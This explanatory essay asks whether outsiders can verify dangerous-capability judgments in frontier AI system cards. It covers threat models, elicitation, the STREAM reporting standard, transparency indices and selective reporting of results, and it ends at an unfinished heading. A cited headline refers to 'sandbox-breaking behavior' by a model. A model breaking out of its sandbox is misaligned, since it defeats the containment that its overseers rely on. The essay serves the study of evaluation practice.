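# Can Outsiders Check the Capability Judgments in Frontier AI System Cards?

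## What a system card is and how a capability judgment is made

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, also use the card to state whether the model has reached a level of ability they regard as dangerous, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. That statement is a capability judgment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, treats "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as names for one kind of report.

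### From model cards to risk reports

The format started as a remedy for bias. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected had complained. The proposed card therefore broke down results by age, sex, skin type and similar factors. It had nine headings, ranging from the model's maker and intended uses to ethical considerations and caveats. The paper included two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. The intended readers were engineers, buyers, policymakers and the people a model affected. The format has since spread. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) studied 32,000 model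 cards and reported that a card has a moderate effect on how often people download a model.

Frontier developers adopted the format but changed its main subject from bias to catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, puts catastrophic risk first, and spends only a handful of pages on bias. Other developers write far less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned tests whose results they did not share.

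Anthropic also publishes risk reports, longer documents that argue how large a given risk is and why. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers all its models as of mid-July, so that the card for a later model can focus on what that model changes. The section on misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions, consists largely of eight numbered claims with an argument for each.

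The developer writes all of this about its own product. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, specialist teams tested the model and wrote up their findings, a separate internal team criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy decided together. Outsiders also contribute. The UK government's AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR, and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

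Much depends on the capability judgment. Anthropic sells the same model to everyone as Fable, with strict safeguards, and to customers it has vetted as Mythos, with looser ones. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) explains that at OpenAI, a model's capability tier determines which controls must be in place before the company develops it further or deploys it. Governments also read system cards, and California and the European Union have begun to require this kind of transparency by law.

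Some outsiders read the cards mainly to find fault. Thezvi reviews each new Anthropic card at length. METR tests models itself, and some of its staff helped write the STREAM standard. Luca Righetti of the research institute GovAI has criticised developers for leaving out comparisons with human performance. The Future of Life Institute, a watchdog, publishes assessments of developers' transparency. The academics Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible.

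### From threat model to published verdict

Dunmore, an invented developer, has trained a model called D4 and must decide whether its biological capabilities are dangerous. Dunmore starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. It worries about a person with a science degree but no laboratory training who wants to grow a known pathogen. The threat Anthropic calls CB-1 involves much the same kind of person. Anthropic's other biological and chemical threat, CB-2, involves a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon and, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

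Dunmore uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, defined in its safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. D4 will cross the threshold if it can take the place of an experienced virologist working beside the person in the threat model. Real thresholds are also written descriptions, and developers revise them. In February 2026, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By September, it was asking whether Mythos 5.1 could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. "Not crossed" therefore meant something different in September than it did in February.

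No test directly measures whether a model "can stand in for a virologist", so Dunmore uses proxies. It writes 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong and gives them to practising virologists, who get 40% right. This is the human baseline, the score of people with stated expertise on the same test. Dunmore announces in advance that it will treat a score below 40% as a rule-out, a claim that the evidence shows the model is below the threshold. A score above 40% would not prove D4 dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through months of work. But Dunmore could no longer use this test to rule out the danger. It therefore also arranges expert red-teaming, in which six outside virologists try to get dangerous help from D4 and rate the help they get on a scale borrowed from Anthropic. On that scale, 0 is nothing beyond a textbook, 1 is the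 help of a junior specialist, 3 that of a knowledgeable specialist and 4 that of a world-leading expert. Finally, Dunmore asks ten biologists on its own staff whether they think D4 is above the threshold.

The score depends as much on how hard Dunmore tries to get good answers as on the questions. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. With a plain prompt, D4 scores 36%, which would count as a rule-out. Dunmore then removes the model's trained refusals, gives it a search tool and lets it reason for longer, and the score rises to 55%. Jumps this large do happen. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance when the testers replaced their standard scaffold with an experimental one. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long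 tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several of its biology results from an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards, because the finished model tended to refuse.

Even choosing which result to report takes some judgment, because a developer tests several snapshots of a model during training, and the snapshots have different strengths. To be cautious, Anthropic counted scores from every snapshot when it assessed Opus 4.6. Small changes to a test can also reorder the models. After Anthropic updated its version of a virology test with images, Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55, whereas Opus 5 had led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is plausible for gaps this small, but it means the ranking is unreliable.

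Dunmore now has a score of 55%, which is higher than the virologists' score. Four of the six red-teamers give D4 a 1, and two give it a 3, which on this scale is close to a judgment that the model has crossed the threshold. Nine of the ten staff biologists think it has not. Dunmore's managers weigh all this and conclude that D4 is below the threshold.

Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, and it treats the model as if it had. If that is a mistake, it denies some users useful answers, but mistakenly ruling out a capability can leave a dangerous model with safeguards that are too weak. Rule-outs are therefore the verdicts that most need checking. The verdict does not always determine the safeguards, though. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 and still kept the expanded biology restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5.

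Dunmore then publishes the system card, which gives the score of 55%, the baseline of 40% and the median expert rating of 1, and states that "on balance" D4 does not cross the threshold. The card includes none of the 200 questions, because a good set of laboratory troubleshooting questions with answers is an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. The card also omits the two ratings of 3, the staff poll and the 36%.

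### Why scores gave way to judgment

If D4 had scored 30% under strong elicitation, Dunmore's own rule would have settled the matter. At 55%, the managers had to make a holistic determination, which means weighing mixed evidence without a fixed rule that turns results into an answer. Frontier developers have also moved toward holistic determinations, largely because their models have saturated the tests, meaning the models score so high that the tests can no longer show they lack the ability. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with thirty attempts at each, and Anthropic conceded that its current cyber tests could no longer track progress. A test can stop being useful for a rule-out well before 100%. In AI research, the same model roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic would have ruled out danger without further argument, and the company relied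 instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of its staff. In July 2026, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of anyone fixing them.

Harder tests would help, but different kinds of evidence would still conflict. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a suite of biology tasks but slightly worse in a trial that measured how much it helped people with expert work. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test with images, where experts averaged 0.221, and it passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on two long virology tasks. But on a task to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens, it met all the criteria for only one. Two chemistry experts found it about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it 0. Red-teamers also reported tenfold errors of scale and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic concluded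 "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2.

There are good reasons to decide this way. CB-2 is about replacing a rare specialist, and the faults that the red-teamers described, such as poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, bear on that more directly than a quiz score does. A fixed rule can also give the wrong result in either direction when the test behind it is poor. But relying on judgment lets a developer explain away an awkward number, and a reader will struggle to tell a good explanation from a convenient one. For example, on a test of covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible,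 but they concern the test itself, so a reader would want to know whether Anthropic would have raised them if the score had been low.

Judgments also depend on earlier judgments. In June 2026 Anthropic described its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than those on previous models. In September it found only modest gains in Mythos 5.1 and ruled out CB-2 again. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasoned that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. Each comparison may be sound, but anyone checking the latest verdict must also check the less clear one from June, and several modest gains can add up to a large one.

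The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each of the company's two biological capability levels, High and Critical, from "additional informational assessments". The headings show which tests count towards which level, but not how much weight each test carries.

### Rerunning, recomputing and reconstructing

An outsider who doubts Dunmore's verdict might want to rerun the test, recompute the published figure or reconstruct the reasoning. Rerunning the test on D4 requires the questions, the grading rules, the exact version of the model and the elicitation methods. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a very detailed report may not be enough, because the model version, the scaffold or the test may be private. Recomputing the figure from the recorded grades requires the data but no access to the model. Reconstructing the reasoning means following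 it from the results to the verdict, including what each piece of evidence counted for and what result would have changed the verdict.

It is easy to have one of these without the others. Suppose that Dunmore sends a university group the 200 grades, with the questions blanked out, and the six expert ratings. The group counts 110 correct answers, or 55%, and finds a median rating of 1, which confirms every published number. It still cannot tell why the managers gave the median rating more weight than a test score above the virologists' own, or how they interpreted the two ratings of 3. Another group writes its own questions and runs them on the public version of D4, which refuses most of them and scores 12%. That result doesn't show whether Dunmore's 55% was right. Or Dunmore might keep every question and grade secret but publish its full argument, which is that the questions cover single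 faults, every plan from the red-teaming contained an error that a beginner would miss, and one complete plan without such an error would have reversed the verdict. An outsider could then reconstruct the judgment and criticize it, but would have to take the facts on trust.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptive claims, that a model achieves a certain score, and normative claims, that it is safe enough. Rerunning an evaluation or recomputing its results can confirm a score, but a normative claim also needs reasons for setting the threshold where it is and for judging that the score falls below it. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers almost never publish their reasons for the thresholds behind their red-team summaries.

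Outsiders can check some results in the Opus 4.6 system card much more fully than others. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, 15 times and published the machine type, the time limits and its own connecting code. A well-funded outsider could come close to repeating that test, which appears among the general capability results. The judgment on AI research rested mainly on impressions and a staff survey, and outsiders have no comparable way to check it.

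Agreement with a verdict is a weaker check than any of these. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), thezvi called these threshold assessments "a function of vibes" but said they mostly lead to good decisions. He accepted that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, and asked what higher number would have put it above. He rejected Anthropic's verdict on AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had ruled out the AI research threshold for Mythos 5.1 partly because it saw no sustained doubling. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi judged reasonably close in ability, so his objection is strong but not decisive. In biology, he agreed with Anthropic, but the company had stated no trigger that he could hold it to.

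## What the reports say and omit about the tests

An outsider who wants to rerun a test or recompute a score needs to know how the developer ran it. STREAM, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists those details. One of its eight authors works independently, and the others come from GovAI, METR, Stanford and SecureBio, an organisation that writes biology tests for AI models. They started from an earlier checklist by Righetti and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

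### How STREAM grades a report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Three criteria cover the threat behind a test, nine its construction and grading, three elicitation, three the model's results, and five the human baseline or a substitute for it. Those 23 apply to each test separately. The other five cover how the developer got from the results to a verdict, and can apply once to the whole report.

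A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for full credit, which usually requires something more. For the number of questions, the minimum is stating how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how the developer chose the part. McCaslin and colleagues do not think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise the tests independently unless it earns full credit on every criterion.

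The details must be in the report itself. A developer that uses a published test but leaves out the published expert scores gets no credit for them, even though a reader could look them up. The exception is hazardous details, which a developer may withhold if an independent party confirms having seen them.

STREAM grades only the reporting. Dunmore could copy its 200 questions from a school textbook and still get full marks if it described them fully, because a reader could then see that the test was too easy. For the same reason, McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

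### What a reader cannot work out from a bare score

Suppose Dunmore had published only that D4 scored 55% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A reader would not know whether the test was relevant to a beginner who needs help at the bench or to a team of specialists designing something new. To meet the minimum on this point, Dunmore would have to name the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that would help. The reader also would not know whether the 55% affected the verdict. Dunmore would have to state whether a score on this test could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, it would also have to give the score ranges that count as such evidence and state whether it set them before running the test, since a developer that sets them after seeing the score can choose ranges that support the verdict it wants.

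The first group also requires a sample question with an answer, which is often the quickest way to show how hard a test is. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example for developers to imitate. They blacked out the pathogen and the genetic change but left the structure of the task visible, and noted that the question was in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

The second group covers how the test works. The number of questions matters because chance affects scores more on a short test. A score of 55% has a margin of about seven percentage points either way with 200 questions, and about 17 with 33 questions. The format matters because a model can guess at multiple-choice questions or pick up cues from the wording of the options. Differences in format also affect comparisons. OpenAI, for example, ran SecureBio's virology test in an easier format than the one SecureBio later recommended. The quality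 of the answer key matters too. Models have levelled off well below 100% on several biology tests, which suggests that some of the official answers are wrong. On such a test, a score that seems to leave room for improvement may already be close to the ceiling.

Open-ended answers need a grader. If people grade them, a reader needs to know the graders' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a language model grades them, the reader needs to know which model, what instructions it had, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders give higher marks to models from their own family. A strict grader can also lower scores, for example by rejecting a correct answer given in different units.

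Elicitation has its own group. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer or that the testers used it badly, and readers can't tell which without the details. For D4, elicitation alone accounted for the difference between 36% and 55%. The report must at least list the methods for each test, including prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding. Full credit also requires limits on time or output length and, where possible, sample prompts. The report must also identify the model version and the safeguards that were active. On two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, so readers can't assume that removing safeguards raises scores.

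An average result may not be enough, because it describes what the model usually does, and a single dangerous answer can matter more than a hundred useless ones. McCaslin and colleagues therefore expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. They also require a measure of uncertainty, and either results under other test conditions or a statement that there were none.

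Finally, a reader needs something to compare the score with. "Expert" could mean a virologist with twenty years of lab experience or a biologist from an unrelated field, so a developer that includes a human baseline should report how many people took part, how it recruited them, what they scored, and what time, tools and pay they had. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Earlier models are a weak substitute because each small improvement can look unremarkable, even though the ability may have grown a great deal after several releases.

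These omissions can mislead in opposite directions. Poorly motivated experts set a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so elicitation matters more when checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped write STREAM. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM did, so no developer could have written its report to fit the checklist. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about these tests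 to make grading worthwhile.

For most tests, two of the three authors graded independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one author first graded the Gemini report, though all three reviewed the grades. They then sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections.

The totals are out of 23 criteria, although STREAM has 28. Reed and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is consistent with some of the criteria being alternatives. Three criteria apply if people grade the answers, and three parallel ones apply if a model does. Another three apply if there is a human baseline, and two if there is none. Counting only one set of grading criteria and leaving out the two for tests without a baseline gives 23. Fewer apply to a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader.

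Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met for at least one test. No report even partly met the other seven. The total of 16 makes the reports look more complete than they are, because it combines the best parts of all three. The best-described test was ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, for which OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. OpenAI's account of a set of long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

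The count also gives every criterion equal weight. The seven that no report met include sample questions, a statement of what evidence would have changed the verdict, and a detailed account of elicitation. Omitting the account of elicitation particularly weakens a conclusion that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 report that evaluations give only a lower bound on a model's potential abilities, and without the elicitation details, a reader cannot judge how far the model's abilities might exceed that bound. Developers may have reason to withhold these details, which could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing what is safe and letting an independent party check the rest.

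Other gaps would have been easy to fill. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A reader needs both to tell whether a model really did better than the experts, and each company already had a competitor's report as an example of how to present the figures it left out.

The study is small and covers only one kind of test for one area of risk. It acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades, and says that reports seemed to be becoming more detailed over time.

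### A missing baseline and a private test

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on its chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each test, as one would expect. Reed and colleagues then added expert scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

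The same figures from Google now supported a different reading. If only a score below the expert level can rule out a dangerous ability, none of these tests clearly did so. These results do not prove the model dangerous, and neither did D4's 55%. Reed and colleagues also point out that the comparison on the virology test favors the model, because the experts had to find every correct option while the model had to pick only one. Google could have avoided some of this confusion by publishing the expert scores itself and explaining any differences in format.

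The second case is a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. According to the report, the questions test knowledge of biological weapons and of "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". They might ask for facts found in any reference book, or they might require the model to plan a sequence of steps and anticipate what would go wrong. A good answer might be a general summary or a precise technical instruction. The same score would be trivial or alarming depending on what the questions require and what counts as a good answer. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but readers can learn little from comparing the score with it unless they have some idea of the questions.

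One example question would have helped a great deal. Publishing a whole test could ruin it, because later models might train on the questions, but publishing a single question carries much less of that risk. The need for secrecy about weapons doesn't rule out an example either, since OpenAI published partly redacted ones from a biological test in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends one example question for each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, yet none of the three reports gave an example.

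### Wider surveys of AI documentation

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

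Much of the index does not concern dangerous capabilities. Thirty-four of its 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, and others cover how people use the model after release. A company could lose most of its points on these indicators and still describe its biology tests well. But the index's findings on testing match those of the STREAM comparison. Companies run many tests on their flagship models but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Overlap usually inflates scores, so it is a smaller problem for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for a claim that it is highly capable.

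The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the difference doesn't show how much openness declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution about the comparison. The 2025 edition also added companies that the team had not scored before. Some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

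xAI scored about 80% in *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) but 14 in the Transparency Index, which shows how much a score depends on the method. *AI Transparency Atlas* used three language models to search public documents and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent, and it weighted safety topics heavily. The high score is also hard to reconcile with the view in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) that xAI's first extensive model card was the one for Grok 4.6, which came out months later. A language model can check whether a topic appears, but this doesn't show whether anyone could repeat the test.

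Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, addresses checking more directly because it rates how well the documents support individual claims. Of the 412 safety, evaluation and alignment claims it covers, only 38.1% were well supported (uncertainty range 33.5% to 42.8%), and 20.1% had no adequate support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

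These percentages do not apply to frontier system cards. The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project at Stanford. A volunteer's card for a small model is very different from a 200-page Anthropic report. The longer report could support a larger share of its claims, or it could contain more supported and unsupported claims in similar proportions. Finding out would require doing the same count on system cards.

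### Reporting in 2026

No one appears to have published a STREAM grading of any 2026 system card, or a second version of the standard, but other formats have appeared. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short standard summary of a model's evaluations. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines a reporting form with records of the test runs and background on each benchmark. It is deliberately permissive, whereas STREAM is a checklist that a report can fail. More formats may not help much, since Mamirov and colleagues list the number of competing proposals as one reason documentation stays inconsistent.

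Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Their companion index, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists 28 cards from nine developers. Even with this much material, Campsie and colleagues found it hard to compare models. Developers often run different tests, and when they report the same test, they may use different questions, tools or amounts of reasoning. STREAM's second and third groups cover these details.

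There are signs of better practice. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives an average expert score beside the model's score on the virology test with images, the comparison Google left out in 2025. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its report gives the dates of access and states that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter, so readers know the filter did not lower the scores. But SecureBio is an outside tester, and a developer's own card may be less clear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) still describes misuse assessments as "frequently opaque in their implementation".

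Outsiders can now fill in some missing baselines. SecureBio's public dashboard gives all its scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, along with expert scores for comparison. It shows that leading models have outscored the experts. Developers still use some of the older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), for example, lists the open-ended version of ProtocolQA among its biological tests. But once a model has outscored the experts, describing the baseline more fully will not make its score rule out a dangerous capability.

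Developers therefore rely more on red-teaming and on uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. STREAM's first version covers neither. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on uplift trials, such as explaining how the developer chose the task and whether it consulted specialists. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends reporting the participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system. Details about the task matter because a safe trial rarely matches the threat closely. It may last days where a real attempt would take months, or use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. Anthropic's decision to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 drew on experts' ratings and on the faults they found in the model's plans. STREAM would therefore not assess an important part of the evidence for that decision, even if the report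 received full marks.

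## Results left out or reported under one condition only

A developer can describe every test fully and still mislead readers by choosing which results to report. Dunmore's card gave D4's score of 55% and left out its score of 36%. This omission did little harm because the higher score is the one relevant to the danger. If Dunmore had published only the 36%, every line of the card would still have been true, but D4 would have appeared to perform worse than the virologists.

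A card can mislead in the same way if the developer tests the model only with its safeguards on, uses an easier form of a test, scores an early version of the model, leaves out what an outside tester found, or doesn't mention that its own staff disagreed. These choices often have innocent explanations, such as lack of time, but they can still mislead readers.

### One virology test in two formats

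SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work with viruses. For its report on o3 in April 2025, OpenAI used a single-answer format, in which the model picks the one correct option. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct option. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in that format.

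Guessing gets a quarter of questions right in the single-answer format, but only one in 16 in the harder format, where a model must judge whether each of four statements is true. Partial knowledge also helps more in the single-answer format, because a model can recognise the correct option without understanding the rest. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% could be about as high as models can score in that format, which would hide the difference between two good models. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

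SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 card came out, so the example does not show that OpenAI meant to hide o3's progress. OpenAI stated which format it had used. The easier format hid the improvement over o1 but gave both models higher scores, so it did not favour the company in every respect. OpenAI did not warn readers how the format might affect the comparison, although it gave a similar warning for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

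The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more explicit about the virology test. Beam's developers used the recommended format, left out 172 of 279 questions because they require images, and warned that the results do not apply to the full test. They also gave the experts' score on the remaining questions, 21.1%. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 describes the test as having 322 questions. Two reports can therefore name the same test but use different sets of questions, and readers will notice only if both reports give the number of questions.

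### Results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, argue that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards and report both sets of results. Results without safeguards indicate what people could do with the model if they tricked it into answering, retrained it or stole it. Results with safeguards indicate how well the protections work, at least against the attacks the testers tried.

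A test result obtained only with safeguards, or only without them, is ambiguous. A model that refuses every dangerous question may have no dangerous ability, and then even publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could be safe. Or it may have a dangerous ability behind good safeguards, and then the developer must guard the weights and restrict retraining. A model that shows no dangerous ability when tested without safeguards may be safe to release even if it rarely refuses with them on, but the low refusal rate shows that the same safeguards would not protect a more capable successor. A model that has the ability and readily helps should not be on the market until its developer improves the safeguards.

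Bowen and colleagues measured both ability and refusal in four models. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure refusal, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on ability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. A report on ability alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% and 45% on ability and complied about as rarely as o1. With 39 requests, the gap between 10% and 15% is only two answers, but the gap between GPT-4o and the other models is too large to be chance.

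Few of the cards that Bowen and colleagues examined gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, with figures for chemical and biological tasks. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, and wrote that the model refused more often than earlier ones but did not say how often. Customers could retrain two Gemini 1.5 models on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions, a term it did not define, and published no results with safeguards. Meta publicly described its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which did not specify the version tested. In Meta's hacking tests, models that supposedly had no safeguards still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details for either condition.

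One objection is that a developer who has shown that a model cannot do something dangerous does not also need to show how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still help developers and governments prepare for stronger models. That is a good reason to publish them, but leaving them out does not make a rule-out less sound. Refusals, however, are not evidence of what a model could do if it stopped refusing, so a rule-out based only on the safeguarded model has a serious gap. McCaslin and colleagues also list reporting only the safeguarded model's results as a form of selective disclosure, because it makes models appear less dangerous than they would be after a successful attack.

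Another objection is that a version without safeguards is dangerous because somebody might steal it. Bowen and colleagues think good security can manage that risk. They would also accept less public detail where the results are sensitive, as long as developers state publicly whether a model crossed each threshold and give the methods and full results to a government body. Only that body, and not the public, would then have the information needed to check the verdicts.

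Companies' practices still varied in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table comparing companies, lists two that had tested a helpful-only model and two others that did not say which version they tested.

Even "without safeguards" can have several meanings. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the content filter off, the model still had its refusal training. It rarely refused on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, but on most of a set of protein-design tasks it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. In every run of one task, it refused and then often suggested an "alternative" that partly answered the original request. A grader who counted those runs as failures would have underestimated the model's capability.

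For one group of tasks, SecureBio therefore published two scores, one that counts refusals as zero and one that covers only the answered attempts. The second kind of score can also be misleading. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it had refused more than 90% of the test, and the few questions it answered may not have been typical.

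### The lowest of several scores

A developer that tests several versions of a model can also choose which score to publish. Suppose five versions have the same true ability, and each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. On average, the lowest of the five scores will be about 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. A developer that publishes the lowest score is therefore likely to understate the model's ability, even if each test was fair, which makes it easier to rule out a capability.

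The difference could decide Dunmore's verdict. Suppose all five versions of D4 would get 42% of such questions right in the long run. On a 200-question test, each version's score would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the lowest of the five scores would average about 38%, below the virologists' 40%. A single version would score below 40% about 26% of the time, but at least one of five would do so about 78% of the time. The bias is smaller if Dunmore gives every version the same 200 questions, because an unusually hard set would lower all five scores together.

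In many of its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported whichever snapshot of the model scored highest, so the published score is likely to be a little too high. If even that score is low enough to rule out a dangerous capability, the case for ruling it out is stronger. But small gains over an earlier model are hard to interpret unless the developer chose from a similar number of snapshots both times.

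The number of attempts affects scores even more. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, one company gave its models twelve tries at hacking challenges and counted any success, but often allowed only one try on tests of self-improvement. For multiple-choice biology questions, it scored the consensus of 32 answers. If a model succeeds on 20% of independent attempts, it scores 20% with one try and about 93% if any success in twelve counts. Different rules can be justified, since an attacker can often retry a hack easily. But a low score from single attempts may understate what the model could do with more.

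Comparisons with earlier models can also be selective. Thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's charts often showed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Pro but not GPT-5.4-Pro. The Pro versions use far more computing power per answer, so without GPT-5.4-Pro, a reader cannot tell how much of GPT-5.5-Pro's lead came from a better model and how much from the extra computing power. OpenAI also tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference mattered, which thezvi considered fine in most cases.

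### Outside results that are missing or disagree

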